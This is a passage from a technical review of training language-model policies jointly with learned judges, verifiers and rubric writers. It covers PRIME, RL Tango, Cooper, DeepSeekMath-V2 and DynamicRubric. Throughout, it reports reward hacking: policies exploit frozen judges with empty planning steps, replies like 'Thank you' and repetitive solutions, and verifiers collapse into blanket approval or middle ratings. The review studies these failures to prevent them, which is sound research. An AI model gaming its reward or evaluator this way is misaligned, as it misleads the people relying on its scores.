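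The size of the lead at step 240 is uncertain. PRIME's average was 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160, then rose 4.5 points by step 240. The results table gives only one checkpoint for the checker-only run, so an unusually good or bad checkpoint could change the gap noticeably. Still, PRIME did at least as well as the checker-only run on all seven benchmarks. With other training algorithms, the gain was 3.6 points for PPO, 1.8 for REINFORCE (a simpler method with no baseline) and 1.7 for GRPO.

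To test the effect of updating the judge, Cui and colleagues used one they had already trained on about 500,000 answers from other models. When they froze it, it was highly accurate at first at telling correct rollouts from wrong ones, but gradually became less accurate as the policy trained. Judges that kept updating became more accurate. The policy also did better when this pretrained judge was updated than when it was frozen.

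The plain copy of the starting model worked even better, although it had not been trained as a judge before the run. It began identical to the reference model, so it initially gave every token a score of zero. Cui and colleagues suggest that it did better because it learned only from the policy's own rollouts. Developers can therefore skip a separate stage of judge training, at least when a checker can label every batch.

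By default, PRIME scores the tokens in each batch before the judge trains on that batch. Scoring the answers again after the update made the judge more accurate on them, as expected once it had seen their labels, but barely changed the policy's training reward. In the two-equation model, updating the judge before the policy damped the swings. PRIME may not have benefited because it had no large swings to damp.

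The researchers also tried using the judge as a value model, so that it only supplied a baseline for the checker's reward. The policy then averaged 36.6%, slightly below the 37.8% it averaged when the same kind of judge supplied rewards.

When trained from base models without the initial fine-tuning, PRIME improved very quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps. Cui and colleagues suspect it levelled off because the policy's answers had become less varied. That would weaken the judge too, since it learns token scores from the differences between answers.

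### The trouble with scoring unfinished answers

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that PRIME's training constrains only the judge's total score for a finished answer, while the policy learns from the judge's scores for parts of it. Many ways of dividing the same total among the tokens fit the answer's label equally well, so the judge may reward formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

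They tested this on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. With 0.6 billion parameters, a PRIME-style judge scored 25.4, and the researchers' alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), scored 39.1. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 42.2 and 45.6, and the two judges were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished answers. The weakness is therefore mainly in scoring steps, and it seems worse in small judges.

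IPVRM still needs only final-answer labels, but it trains on every prefix (the part of an answer up to a given token). At each token, it learns to predict from the average log ratio so far whether the answer will end up correct. A sound opening gets a negative label whenever the solution later fails, but over many rollouts its score comes to reflect how often solutions with such openings succeed. That success rate depends on which policy finishes the solution, so the judge needs fresh rollouts as the policy improves.

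When the researchers trained policies with GRPO, IPVRM's scores gave better average results than PRIME on all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. But its scores for single tokens barely predicted success. The researchers took 2,500 possible next tokens, had the policy finish the solution once from each, and found a correlation of 0.02 between a token's score and success. One completion per token is a noisy test, but the result is a reason not to read a token's score as its contribution to the final answer.

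Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that adding up scores gives every step equal credit for the result. Their judge estimates the chance that each prefix contains an error, then predicts the final result from a weighted average that favors the highest estimates. Using only the highest estimate didn't work. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the judge learned to assess that prefix and gave meaningless values for the rest.

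With a 7-billion-parameter model, this judge scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.5 for Yuan and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues leave training a policy with the judge to future work. They also point out that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, in which case the label wrongly marks every step as sound.

### Why summed rewards invite exploitation

A policy rewarded with the sum of its step scores can raise that sum by writing more steps. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), this was enough to make training collapse at step 25 of the run. The judge had learned from human labels for individual steps and stayed frozen while the policy trained. It scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. By step 80 of the run, the policy averaged about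 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

The PURE method values a step by the lowest score from that step onwards, and gives steps after the worst one a value of zero. Suppose the judge scores four steps at 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2, with the mistake in the third. Summing the scores gives the first step a value of 1.3, and inserting another empty planning step scored at 0.9 would raise that to 2.2. PURE gives each of the first three steps −0.6 and the last one zero, so the extra planning step gains nothing.

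This kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but around step 270 the policy began to exploit the frozen judge with empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you". The judge scored these highly because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this, and the best checkpoint averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the judge alone and 48.3% for checked answers alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. Without it, the three averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%, so the checked answers improved stability more than accuracy.

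PRIME also sums its token scores, yet it ran for 592 steps without collapsing. Unlike the runs that collapsed, it keeps updating its judge and has the checker score every rollout. Cheng and colleagues' runs with summed rewards and a frozen judge collapsed even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. Neither group tested an updated judge with so few checked answers, so it's unclear which difference mattered more.

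Some later methods update the judge but avoid long sums by using averages, which don't grow just because an answer gets longer. *rePIRL* (2026) trains a token-scoring judge alongside the policy and uses the average token score in the judge's loss. IPVRM's judge also trains on averages.

### Implicit rewards for agents

Token scores are harder to use on long sequences, and an agent can produce these by taking many actions in one task and writing out its reasoning before each. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts PRIME's idea in a method called iStar, which gives one score to each action together with the reasoning before it.

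iStar trains its judge on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, using a loss like the one used to learn from human preferences. It can therefore use graded results, whereas PRIME's loss is designed for right-or-wrong labels. The reference model is the previous version of the policy rather than its starting point, so an action scores well if the judge gives it a higher probability than that previous version did. iStar computes separate advantages for the action and the whole attempt, then adds them.

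On WebShop, a simulated online store, agents trained with iStar completed 86.5% of tasks, averaged over three runs. PRIME reached 81.5%, and training on outcomes alone with the same algorithm reached 77.4%. PRIME did about as well as iStar early on but then stopped improving and fluctuated sharply. In a single-run comparison, scoring tokens instead of actions lowered iStar's success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%. This supports the explanation that token scores are too noisy for such long tasks.

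The gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which agents pursue social goals and GPT-4o grades the outcome. On the hard scenarios, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or by about 2% and 7%. Liu and colleagues report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as improvements of 14% and 48%.

The choice of reference model may matter more in some settings than in others. Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards whether PRIME's judge used the starting model or the current policy as its reference. In Gao and colleagues' system, switching from the starting model to the current policy raised their smallest Qwen model's average score from 15.2% to 16.7%.

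### How much the checker explains

The checker labels the answers that train PRIME's judge, and its results also go directly into the policy's advantages. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, the checker adds 1.33 more to the correct answer's advantage than to each wrong one's. The judge would have to favour a wrong answer by more than that to reverse the order at a given token, so even a fairly poor judge may do limited damage.

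Cui and colleagues kept the checker's reward in every version of PRIME they tested. Their experiments show that updating the judge makes it more accurate, but not that an updated judge could keep training stable without the checker's reward. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this reward matters a great deal, since the model eventually exploited the judge in every run without it. However, their judge was frozen.

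Labelling every rollout doesn't guarantee a good judge either. When Gao and colleagues updated IPVRM on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without correcting for uneven labels, the judge's accuracy soon fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen judge. On easy prompts nearly every answer is correct, so the judge can lower its loss by rating every answer correct.

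Their main correction gives rarer results more weight. If three of four answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one gets 0.75, so the correct and wrong answers have equal total weight. They also adjust the judge's threshold for each prompt's difficulty. Either change stabilised training, and using both worked best. PRIME's prompt filter may have prevented the same problem in PRIME by removing the prompts with the most lopsided mix of correct and wrong answers.

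The table compares PRIME with training on the checker's results alone. The first row comes from Cui and colleagues, the next four from Gao and colleagues, and the last from Liu and colleagues. The three groups used different tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model and tests | Checker only | PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics and code | 36.9% | 41.0% | +4.1 |
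| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 33.5% | 34.4% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 4.2% | 3.9% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 9.8% | 9.2% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 77.4% | 81.5% | +4.1 |

Gao and colleagues were testing PRIME as a competitor to their own method, and their checker-only runs used GRPO, so the small differences they found don't refute the original result. But those differences make it doubtful that PRIME reliably adds four points. The checker probably accounts for most of PRIME's stability, while the judge can speed up learning and sometimes improves the final policy.

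The checker also misses some faults. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which doubled the weight of the judge's rewards, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that the checker still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The frozen judge didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Updating the judge on the checker's results would not have helped, since the checker had accepted those solutions.

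## Training verifiers and reward models on checked answers

PRIME's judge computes its scores by comparing two models' token probabilities, without outputting a verdict. Other schemes train a separate judge to read a whole solution and output whether it is correct. The training labels still come mainly from a program that checks final answers.

### A verifier that writes out its checks

In *RL Tango* (2025), the policy and the judge are both language models with 7 billion parameters. The policy writes a solution step by step. The judge, a verifier, comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The judge started from a general model that was weaker at mathematics than the policy.

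The policy receives two rewards. One is the checker's usual 1 or 0 for the final answer. Each of the solution's K steps also earns +1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not. The step rewards therefore add up to between −1 and 1 however long the solution is, which limits what the policy can gain by adding steps. The researchers compute a group-relative advantage from each reward and combine them:

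A = (1 − α) × A(outcome) + α × A(steps).

The weight α starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early, when the policy is still exploring, and very little by the time the policy might have learned to exploit it.

The verifier is also trained by reinforcement learning. It writes five analyses of the same solution, and each earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the checker's result, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. The reward does not depend on whether the verdicts on individual steps are right, so these improve only if checking the steps carefully helps the verifier reach the right final verdict.

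The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps to learn the format and become reasonably accurate. After that, the policy takes three training steps for each verifier step, because the policy improves more slowly.

After 200 policy steps, the jointly trained policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained only on the checker's results. Three of the benchmarks have just 30 or 40 problems each. On the two larger ones, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the gain averaged 6.9 points. Overall gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, at 9.5 and 9.8 points. All these comparisons use the same number of policy steps, but joint training takes more compute because it also updates a second model, which writes an analysis of every solution.

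Although it was trained without step labels, the verifier got better at judging steps. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, compared with 32.6 for an instruction-tuned version of its starting model.

To see what each model contributed, the researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a much simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. Training both models gave the best policy and the best verifier. When they froze the policy, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off. When they froze the verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps, then improved as α shrank, but finished below a policy trained without any verifier. The researchers blame the frozen verifier's inaccurate judgments of reasoning steps. This shows how much a poor verifier can hold back a policy early in training, but it isn't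 evidence against freezing a good one.

### When every solution gets the same verdict

At the start of *RL Tango*'s training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. If 80% of solutions are wrong, this earns the verdict reward 80% of the time without any checking. The behavior is also hard to unlearn, because when all five analyses of a correct solution end in "incorrect", they all earn a verdict reward of zero. With no difference between them, that reward provides no training signal, a problem called advantage collapse.

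Such a verifier misleads the policy too. Suppose it also marks every step as incorrect. Each step of a five-step solution then scores −0.2, and each step of a ten-step solution scores −0.1. In a group with one of each, the average step score is −0.13, so the longer solution gets a positive step advantage only because it has more steps.

The researchers addressed this by weighting the verifier's advantages according to whether the solution was right or wrong, with each weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in that group. With 80 wrong solutions and 20 right ones, an analysis of a right solution counts twice as much as one of a wrong solution. The correction is only partial, since wrong solutions still have twice the total influence (80 against 40). The weighting also has to start early, because an advantage of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

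*Critique to Verify* (2025) reports the same collapse when about 75% of the training answers were wrong. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers fixed it. Correct proofs may be too scarce to balance the data this way. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models made more by repairing flawed proofs using experts' suggestions. This added about 1,200 correct proofs to about 2,000 expert-labelled ones, although other language models, not experts, checked the repairs.

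In joint training, the imbalance can reverse as the policy improves. The verifier may then learn to approve everything, which was also a risk for IPVRM's judge on easy prompts. Weights fixed at the start would make this worse. *RL Tango* recalculates its weights throughout the run, using a moving average over recent batches.

A verifier can also drift towards approval because approving takes fewer words. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that verifiers of written proofs tend to be too permissive early in training. Their approvals are short, whereas a rejection has to explain where the proof fails. The original form of GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so each token in a 200-token approval gets ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token rejection. Approvals that happen to be correct are therefore reinforced strongly. Weighting all tokens equally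 instead produced long, repetitive analyses. The researchers combined the two schemes, giving 60% of the weight to dividing by length and 40% to weighting tokens equally.

They also found that a verifier's reasoning could break down while its verdicts still earned rewards. The verifier began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself or give abrupt verdicts, and training reinforced these habits whenever the verdict happened to be right. In the failed runs they inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs, so a team that reads the verifier's output only every 50 steps could easily miss them. They added a second language model to look for these signs and cancel the reward when it found them.

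These problems can get worse if one network is both policy and verifier. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the verifier came to answer "yes" to almost every question about whether a response met a requirement. Because the policy and verifier shared weights, an update to the policy could also make the verifier more lenient, which raised the policy's reward. Within 400 steps, the model's score on an instruction-following test had fallen by about 19 points.

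*$V_1$* (2026) describes two other failures in a shared network that writes and rates computer programs. The verifier's reward was 1 − |v − y|, where v is its rating from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A rating of 0.5 always earned a reward of 0.5, and the verifier began giving every program that rating. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward unless the rating was within 0.2 of y. The network also learned to write empty programs, because it could easily recognise them as wrong. The researchers prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. Separate networks avoid this incentive because the verifier's reward doesn't train the policy.

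### Learning from a checker that rejects correct answers

*RL Tango* treats the checker's results as correct, but answer checkers make mistakes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Of the 360 solutions it accepted, 345 were correct (96% precision), but the test contained 549 correct solutions, so it accepted only 63% of them (its recall). It typically rejected correct solutions because their answers were in an unexpected format.

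Therefore, only the checker's acceptances are fairly reliable labels. Of the 738 solutions it rejected, 204 (28%) were correct. A judge trained on these rejections would learn to mark down correct work with unusual formatting.

*Cooper* uses the checker only where it is reliable. Its judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that takes the question, the reference answer and the solution as input. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,700 solutions for which Math-Verify and a language model had agreed on the label. During joint training, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the judge alone scores them. To update the judge, the researchers pick one solution that the checker accepts. A language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, trying again until the checker rejects the result. The judge is then trained to score the original above the rewrite, with the same loss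 used for human preferences. If a problem yields no usable pair, it is left out of the judge's update.

The table shows results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, in percent.

| Test | Before training | Checker only | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.10 | 76.44 | 30.78 | 77.02 |
| SVAMP | 84.60 | 87.26 | 72.04 | 87.65 |
| MATH-500 | 54.63 | 57.55 | 29.70 | 58.05 |
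| OlympiadBench | 20.17 | 23.33 | 1.43 | 23.22 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.33 | 42.83 | 11.89 | 44.17 |
| Average | 54.57 | 57.48 | 29.17 | 58.02 |

The averages in the table come from the five scores above them. For the frozen judge, the paper instead prints an average of 38.91%, which doesn't match its own scores and understates the collapse. (Its average for the untrained policy, 54.93%, is also slightly off.)

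The collapse came around step 120, when the frozen judge's average score jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. The updated judge's scores stayed near 0.5. A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, averaging 24.80% with the frozen judge and 42.69% with the updated one.

The PRIME experiments left open whether an updated judge can keep training stable when the policy receives no reward directly from the checker. In *Cooper*'s runs, an updated judge was enough, but it could read the reference answer, which makes its task much easier than judging a solution alone.

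It's less clear why the updates worked. Hong and colleagues argue that the judge adapts to the policy and closes loopholes before they accumulate. But every negative example is a rewritten correct solution, so the judge never trains on the policy's own wrong answers. If the policy found a kind of nonsense that scored well, the negatives would not include it. Perhaps the constant small changes to the judge make any one loophole hard to exploit for long.

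The benefit over using the checker alone was small, at 0.54 points for the first policy and 0.50 for the Llama policy. A team with similar problems and reference answers could have got nearly the same results without training a judge.

The updated judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled solutions, stayed near 89.7% throughout training, varying by less than half a point. This shows that the updates didn't damage the judge's existing ability to grade solutions, but it doesn't show how well the judge scored the policy's latest answers. The frozen judge had an accuracy of 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy still learned to exploit it.

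The theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover, has a stricter standard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a sound verifier must resist every possible prover, and that an average over a set of examples can't establish this. A policy in training is more like a determined prover than a random sample, because training favours any wrong answer that the judge accepts.

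### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Suppose the policy has to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, and it cancels the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the same method would wrongly reduce 26/63 to 2/3. A checker that compares only final answers can't distinguish this solution from one that uses a valid method.

Training a verifier on the checker's results can make this worse. *RL Tango* would reward a verifier's verdict if it approved the solution, but not if it identified the invalid cancellation and called the solution incorrect. *Cooper* could use the same solution as a positive example.

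Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when used as verifiers, often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Many problems also ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check.

### Checking the verifier's reasons

Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek, alternated between training a proof verifier and training a policy that writes proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal flaws. The verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a score. If its output has the right format, its reward is 1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|. The same formula led the verifier in *$V_1$* to give everything a middle rating, but Shao and colleagues don't report that problem.

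A verifier could also give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Because the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, some of it may come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

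The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score).

The policy's assessment of its proof scores well if it agrees with the verifier's score and the meta-verifier rates it as sound. A worthless proof can get a reward of 0.24 if the policy assesses it accurately, but gets 0 if the policy rates it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The policy therefore gets some reward for an accurate assessment when it can't solve the problem, but much less than for a correct proof.

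In each round, the verifier trains first and the policy then starts from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. As the policy improves, it writes proofs with subtler faults, and these become training examples for the verifier once they have labels. Labelling them by hand takes longer as the problems get harder, so the researchers automated it:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof.
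2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault, several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes its label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a label of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. But the judge and its meta-verifier produced these labels, so they did not come from outside the system being trained.

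Repeating the analysis helps with faults that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, all 64 analyses miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they all miss it 94% of the time, and the flawed proof gets a perfect label. Training the next verifier on that label reinforces the oversight. The policy may have the same weakness, since it starts from the verifier's weights.

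The best evidence for the system comes from outside this loop. Mathematicians judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results relied on a long search in which the model wrote, checked and revised many proofs. The experiments don't include a run with the verifier frozen after the first round, so they don't show how much its later updates contributed.

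### Faults that several verifiers miss

Larger systems in 2026 built on this design. MiniMax's *MaxProof* combines an aligned verifier with proof refinement and search, which took the company's M3 model past the gold-medal threshold on two olympiads. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to write proofs with largely the same rewards as *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but without the reward for self-assessment. They also trained a second copy to imitate how a DeepSeek model writes, checks and revises proofs. During the 2026 Olympiad, each of these two models checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

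The system officially scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of language models that graded the proofs after the contest. The two estimates closely matched throughout the run. Their whole discrepancy with the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the error was probably a "shared blind spot" of model-based verification, not random noise in their own verifier.

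An error of two points is small for the whole contest, but all of it was on problems the system had failed to solve. Accurate verdicts on such problems would also matter most for training a policy. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is right about difficult proofs.

People can check such labels without grading every proof. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang and colleagues kept only proofs on which five judgments from three language models agreed. They sorted these into 30 groups by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote the proof. People checked a sample from each group, and the researchers discarded the 12 groups in which people disagreed with the models too often. In the other 18, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for labelling everything by hand. In joint training,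 each updated policy would be a new source of proofs, so people would need to repeat the checks as the policy changed.

Formal proof software can provide outside labels for the reasoning itself. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on PRM800K, a well-known set of human step labels. Lean is needed only to build the training data, so the finished verifier can read ordinary proofs directly. The researchers suggest using the verifier to reward a policy. However, the wrong steps in its training data all come from mistakes by Anthropic's Claude, and a policy trained against the verifier could learn to make different mistakes.

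## Rewriting rubrics as the policy improves

For open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a short story, developers often give the judge a rubric and score each answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8. The judge then consists of a rubric writer, which produces the criteria for each prompt, and a grader, which decides whether an answer meets them. Most of the schemes below change the criteria during training and leave the grader frozen.

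### How criteria saturate

Early in training, a criterion such as "the answer is clear and helpful" separates good answers from bad ones. Once every answer meets it, it adds the same amount to every score. This leaves the group-relative advantages unchanged, so the criterion no longer affects training. Researchers call this saturation. Raising the criterion's weight doesn't help, because every score still rises by the same amount.

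*RuACT* (2026) measures how often a rubric criterion gives every answer in a group the same result, for a 4-billion-parameter policy training on medical questions. Across 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to one group, every answer passed in 35.7% and every answer failed in 25.2%. The criterion therefore gave the policy no training signal in about 61% of cases.

Answers that all pass a criterion may still differ in quality. When a separate language model scored how well such answers met the criterion, its scores differed in 71% of the cases tested. For example, two answers may both mention a drug's side effects, but only one may explain which side effects need urgent care. A finer criterion that requires this explanation can reward the better answer.

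Criteria that every answer fails need a different remedy, since there is no good example to reward. In a test of 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3%. The policy could meet these criteria but rarely did so without being told to.

Saturation can set in quickly. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the average reward under fixed rubrics reached about 95% within roughly 25 steps and stayed there. Updating the rubric writer on a fixed schedule may not prevent saturation. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the schedule of an earlier method, EvoLM, and found that all scores within a group were identical in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

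### What a difference in scores is worth

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) proposes DynamicRubric, a method that bases each rubric on the policy's current answers. For each prompt, the policy samples eight answers. The rubric writer reads all eight and produces yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and the grader applies the same criteria to every answer. The writer and the policy start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B.

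One test question asks for the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence at landfall. Before training, the writer's criteria covered whether an answer used the right formula, showed its steps, followed the required format and stayed on topic. Both candidate answers did all of this, and each scored 15 points. After two rounds of training, the criteria covered whether the answer stated the values it used, treated the hurricane as a disk and worked out its rotation from the wind speed. The better answer then scored 53, while the other, which assumed an implausibly fast rotation, scored 24.

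Most of the new criteria check that a step is present, not that the number it gives is right. The writer is instructed to avoid criteria that need outside knowledge to verify, so a policy might learn to satisfy the new ones with well-presented but wrong estimates.

The argument for separating answers rests on a short calculation. Suppose the policy divides its probability among the sampled answers in shares α₁, α₂ and so on, and the judge gives them scores E₁, E₂ and so on. The average score is

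J = α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + … + α_K E_K.

Moving a small share ε from answer j to answer i adds εE_i and removes εE_j, so J changes by

ε(E_i − E_j).

If two answers score 0.8 and 0.5, moving one percentage point of probability from the second to the first raises the expected score by 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003. If both score 0.8, the move doesn't change the expected score, even if one answer is much better. If the worse answer scores higher, training moves probability toward it. Any small change in how probability is divided among a group of answers is a combination of such moves, so the policy can learn only from the differences between their scores.

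This calculation concerns the average score, but DynamicRubric trains the policy with GRPO, which magnifies small differences between scores. The main dangers are therefore exact ties and small differences caused by noise.

### Two rewards for the rubric writer

The writer's first reward measures how well the rubric separates the policy's current answers. If a fraction v of the answers pass a criterion, the criterion scores v(1 − v), and the reward is the weighted average of these scores across the rubric. With four answers, a criterion scores 0.25, the maximum, if two pass, 0.1875 if three pass, and 0 if all pass or all fail.

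This gives the writer a reason to drop saturated criteria. Suppose a rubric has two criteria and is used to grade four answers. Two answers pass the first criterion, which has weight 3, and all four pass the second, which has weight 1. The rubric's reward is (3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0)/4, or 0.1875, and removing the saturated criterion raises it to 0.25. But any rubric with a single criterion that half the answers pass also earns this maximum, even if it omits other things that matter for the prompt.

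The writer would also earn the same separation reward for a rubric that ranks the answers backwards. If the grader reversed every verdict, v would become 1 − v, and v(1 − v) would stay the same. Each answer's score S would become 1 − S, so answers that scored 0.8 and 0.3 would score 0.2 and 0.7. The writer could also earn the reward with a rubric that separates the answers by something irrelevant, such as whether they use bullet points.

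*RuACT* tests for this problem. It splits a saturated criterion into finer ones that separate the current answers. The split raised the scores' agreement with an independent judge of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled the finer criteria, the scores separated answers slightly more often, but agreement fell to 53.6%, lower than with the original criterion alone.

DynamicRubric gets its direction from a second reward, based on a public dataset called Nectar that has seven ranked answers to each prompt. The writer still sees only the policy's answers, but the grader also applies the resulting rubric to the ranked reference answers. If S_i is the score of the answer ranked i-th, each pair with i ranked above j contributes

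log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i−1)).

For the top two answers, this is −0.47 if the better one scores 0.5 higher, −0.69 if they tie and −0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. The divisor gives most weight to the top of the ranking, so the bottom two of seven answers count 1/32 as much as the top two.

The reference rankings are outside labels, though they came from GPT-4 rather than people. They also cover only the faults in the reference answers. Suppose the better reference answers cite sources, and the policy has learned to invent citations. A criterion that rewards citing sources would still rank the reference answers correctly, but it would also reward the policy's invented citations.

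### What each reward contributed

The researchers tested the trained writers on six sets of answers with known preferences. The writer trained with both rewards averaged 58.1% accuracy. A writer trained without the reference answers averaged 56.9%, and one trained without the separation reward averaged 52.7%. The untrained writer averaged 37.8%.

The reward with no direction did so well alone partly because the writer probably supplies much of the direction itself. A language model asked to list what makes a good answer will mostly name good qualities. The tests also count a tie as an error, which favours any method that breaks ties. On one ranking test, training with both rewards raised accuracy from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure that gives partial credit for a nearly correct order rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

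This comparison measures the rubric writers on fixed answers and doesn't include policies trained with each version. A policy has many more chances to find a criterion that rewards worse answers, so the reference answers may make a bigger difference in joint training than the 1.2 points measured here.

When a prompt has a final answer, that answer can also guide changes to the rubric. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards a criterion only if its score varies across responses and meeting it correlates with a correct final answer.

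### Current and outdated rubric writers

To test whether the rubric writer needs updating, the researchers trained it on the initial policy's answers, then trained the policy against it. In the second round, they continued training the writer on either the updated policy's answers or the initial policy's answers. The updated policy's answers improved the writer more, while more training on the initial policy's answers sometimes made it worse.

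They also trained the updated policy further with either the first-round writer or the second-round one. The second-round writer gave larger gains on all four benchmarks, though the paper shows these results only in a chart. The first comparison is better controlled, since both writers got a second round of training. In this one, the second-round writer had both newer data and more training, so its advantage may not come from the newer data alone. Training a policy with the writer that had a second round on old answers would have separated the two effects.

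### Whether the policies improved

The main comparison is with static rubrics, which a model with 235 billion parameters wrote from the prompts alone. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with two language models deciding the winners. Every policy started from Qwen3-8B.

| Source of the policy's reward | DeepSeek-V4-Flash decides | GPT-4.1 decides |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 | 22.7 |
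| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| Static rubrics | 58.5 | 54.1 |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 67.1 |

DynamicRubric also came first on the three other open-ended benchmarks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating, because the DynamicRubric writer, unlike the static one, is given the current answers and has been trained for the task. The researchers did not train a policy with an untrained writer that was given the answers.

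Language models score all four benchmarks, and a policy can learn to raise its scores from such models without writing better answers, as Liu and colleagues found with Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 may also share some preferences with GPT-4, which ranked the reference answers. But the policies also improved on mathematics, science and coding tests with reference answers, which is evidence that they did not merely learn to score well with a language model.

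Tencent uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer all queries in the AI answering feature of WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test against the previous model, it produced statistically significant gains in search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour. Tencent does not disclose how large the gains were. More time spent may not mean better answers, since users may spend longer when the first answer is unhelpful.

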